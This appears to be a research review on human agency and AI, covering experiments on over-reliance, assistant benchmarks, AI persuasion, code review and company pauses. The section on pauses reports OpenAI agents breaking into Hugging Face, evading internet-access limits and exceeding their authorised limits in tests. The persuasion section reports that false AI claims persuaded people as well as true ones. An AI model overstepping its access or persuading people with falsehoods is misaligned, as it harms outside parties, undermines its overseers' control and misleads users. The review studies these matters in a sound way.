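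People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their results but did not eliminate the pattern.

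Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that people accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. The harm was smaller than these figures suggest, because the questions are designed to mislead and many people would have got them wrong without AI. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the researchers think AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Short puzzles cannot establish that, because someone who accepts a chatbot's answer to a puzzle may still think hard about a major decision such as whether to marry.

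People who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes them less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This could matter more outside the laboratory, where admitting ignorance often leads people to ask a doctor or wait for more evidence.

Overruling AI more often would not necessarily improve people's decisions. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. They could therefore have been right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. Richer ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it but did not help them tell good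 advice from bad.

Everyone in these experiments had real options and determined their own answers, and the experiments measure how well they used that control. Measuring this requires researchers to know the correct answers, which may be impossible with systems far more capable than people. If such a system were right 99.9% of the time and a person always followed it, researchers couldn't tell from her answers whether she was surrendering her judgment or using it well.

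### Do assistants support their users' agency?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants rather than their users. They chose six behaviours that they think support human agency, and gave 25 language models 500 simulated requests to test each one. Another model graded the answers, deducting points for faults such as giving a student the solution when she had asked only for guidance.

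| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without the answer | 33.5% |
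| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models did well at everything. Anthropic's were the best at leaving important decisions to the user, scoring 59.5% against 17.8% for xAI's, but the worst at respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. Newer models did not consistently do better either. They asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones, but the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from about 90% for the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Developers can evidently build assistants that behave in these ways, but making a model more capable does not guarantee that it will.

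Some of the six behaviours are debatable. If a woman has thought about two job offers for weeks and wants an AI to choose, supporting her agency might mean respecting that decision, since refusing takes away an option she wanted. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Their 468 human raters often disagreed with one another, and the AI grader matched the average human rating better than individual people did.

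Each test is a single exchange with an imaginary user, so the benchmark cannot show what happens to real people. An assistant might ask excellent questions and still become the only adviser its user listens to over ten years. A trial that gave people different assistants for a year and then compared how they made decisions would be more informative.

### Changing people's minds

An assistant can also influence what its user decides while leaving the decision to her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to persuade 6,923 participants. In the main experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy in a text chat for about 14 minutes and rated their support again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

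The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

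The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants had little sense of which claims were false.

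A person persuaded by good evidence is still using her own judgment, so persuasion does not necessarily reduce agency. But if she cannot tell good evidence from bad, the quality of her judgment depends on whoever built the AI persuading her. Even if both sides in an election used the same AI, the company that made it could decide which positions it argued for.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but after about four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

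In Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, small pushes from an AI accumulate because nothing reverses them. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, however, moved back towards their earlier opinions, perhaps because of friends, news or forgetting. An assistant that someone talks to every day could renew its influence before it faded. The study did not test repeated conversations of this kind, so it gives little indication of what a lifetime of them would do.

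### Code that nobody reads

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

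The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures imply that people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed increased about ninefold.

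The effect on the product is unclear. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality had not collapsed, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. People at the company still set the target, chose the tools and could have required human review of every change, but they knew less about what they were releasing. If this continued for decades, a company might keep the formal right to reject any change but have few employees who understood the code well enough to do so.

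The data come from records of what developers did, and no employee of the company took part in the analysis. But one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI cannot represent the whole industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found more mixed results. The human review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused much of it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation does not explain all of the difference.

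### Who leads the research at AI companies

AI companies say they have begun to delegate research as well as coding. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that the share of its model development work that Claude "leads" had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic defined what counts as "leading" and used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervise.

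OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set research priorities. This is the company's own account. In October, its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, which suggests that OpenAI still needs its researchers.

Setting priorities could become a formality. Suppose a research director chooses among five projects that an AI proposed, based on results it summarised. She makes the final choice, but the AI has determined most of her options and most of what she knows about them. A better measure of her influence would be how often she rejects all five and whether she can find a sixth without the AI's help.

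### Pauses and withheld releases

In 2026, people could still stop advanced AI systems, though sometimes only after a delay. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, the company said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

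OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, which the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. This delayed OpenAI's progress but did not end it, since Hong's later tests of AI on everyday work included GPT-6.2 Astra.

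These decisions show that a few executives had real options and that their choices had effects. They show much less about everyone else, because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The decisions were also relatively easy, since a company has its own reasons to withhold a product that ignores instructions. It would be harder to give up a system that worked well and made a lot of money, and that is the situation that most worries people who fear gradual disempowerment.

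Companies and governments have found it harder to agree to slow AI development together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

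Open disagreement of this kind is partly a sign of agency, because people could still choose differently. But competition already limits what any one company will do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A binding agreement that companies kept even when it cost them money would be much stronger evidence that societies can steer AI than a pause by one company.

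### What experts expect

For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The percentages do not represent experts in general, because the organisers invited people they considered knowledgeable, and those people chose whether to reply. More importantly, they answered before ChatGPT came out.

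Elon University asked about 300 experts a broader set of questions for *Being Human in 2035* (2025). More of them expected AI to harm people's agency and ability to act independently than to improve it. The reverse was true for decision-making and problem-solving. Both could be true if people make better decisions by following advice they could not have produced themselves. This survey also relied on volunteers.

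Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used a clearer sampling method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 responses, about 15% of those they approached. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Because the question combined these two different outcomes, we can't tell how many respondents expected people to survive without influence. The respondents were also not necessarily experts on how governments and economies would respond, and none had seen a system far more capable than people.
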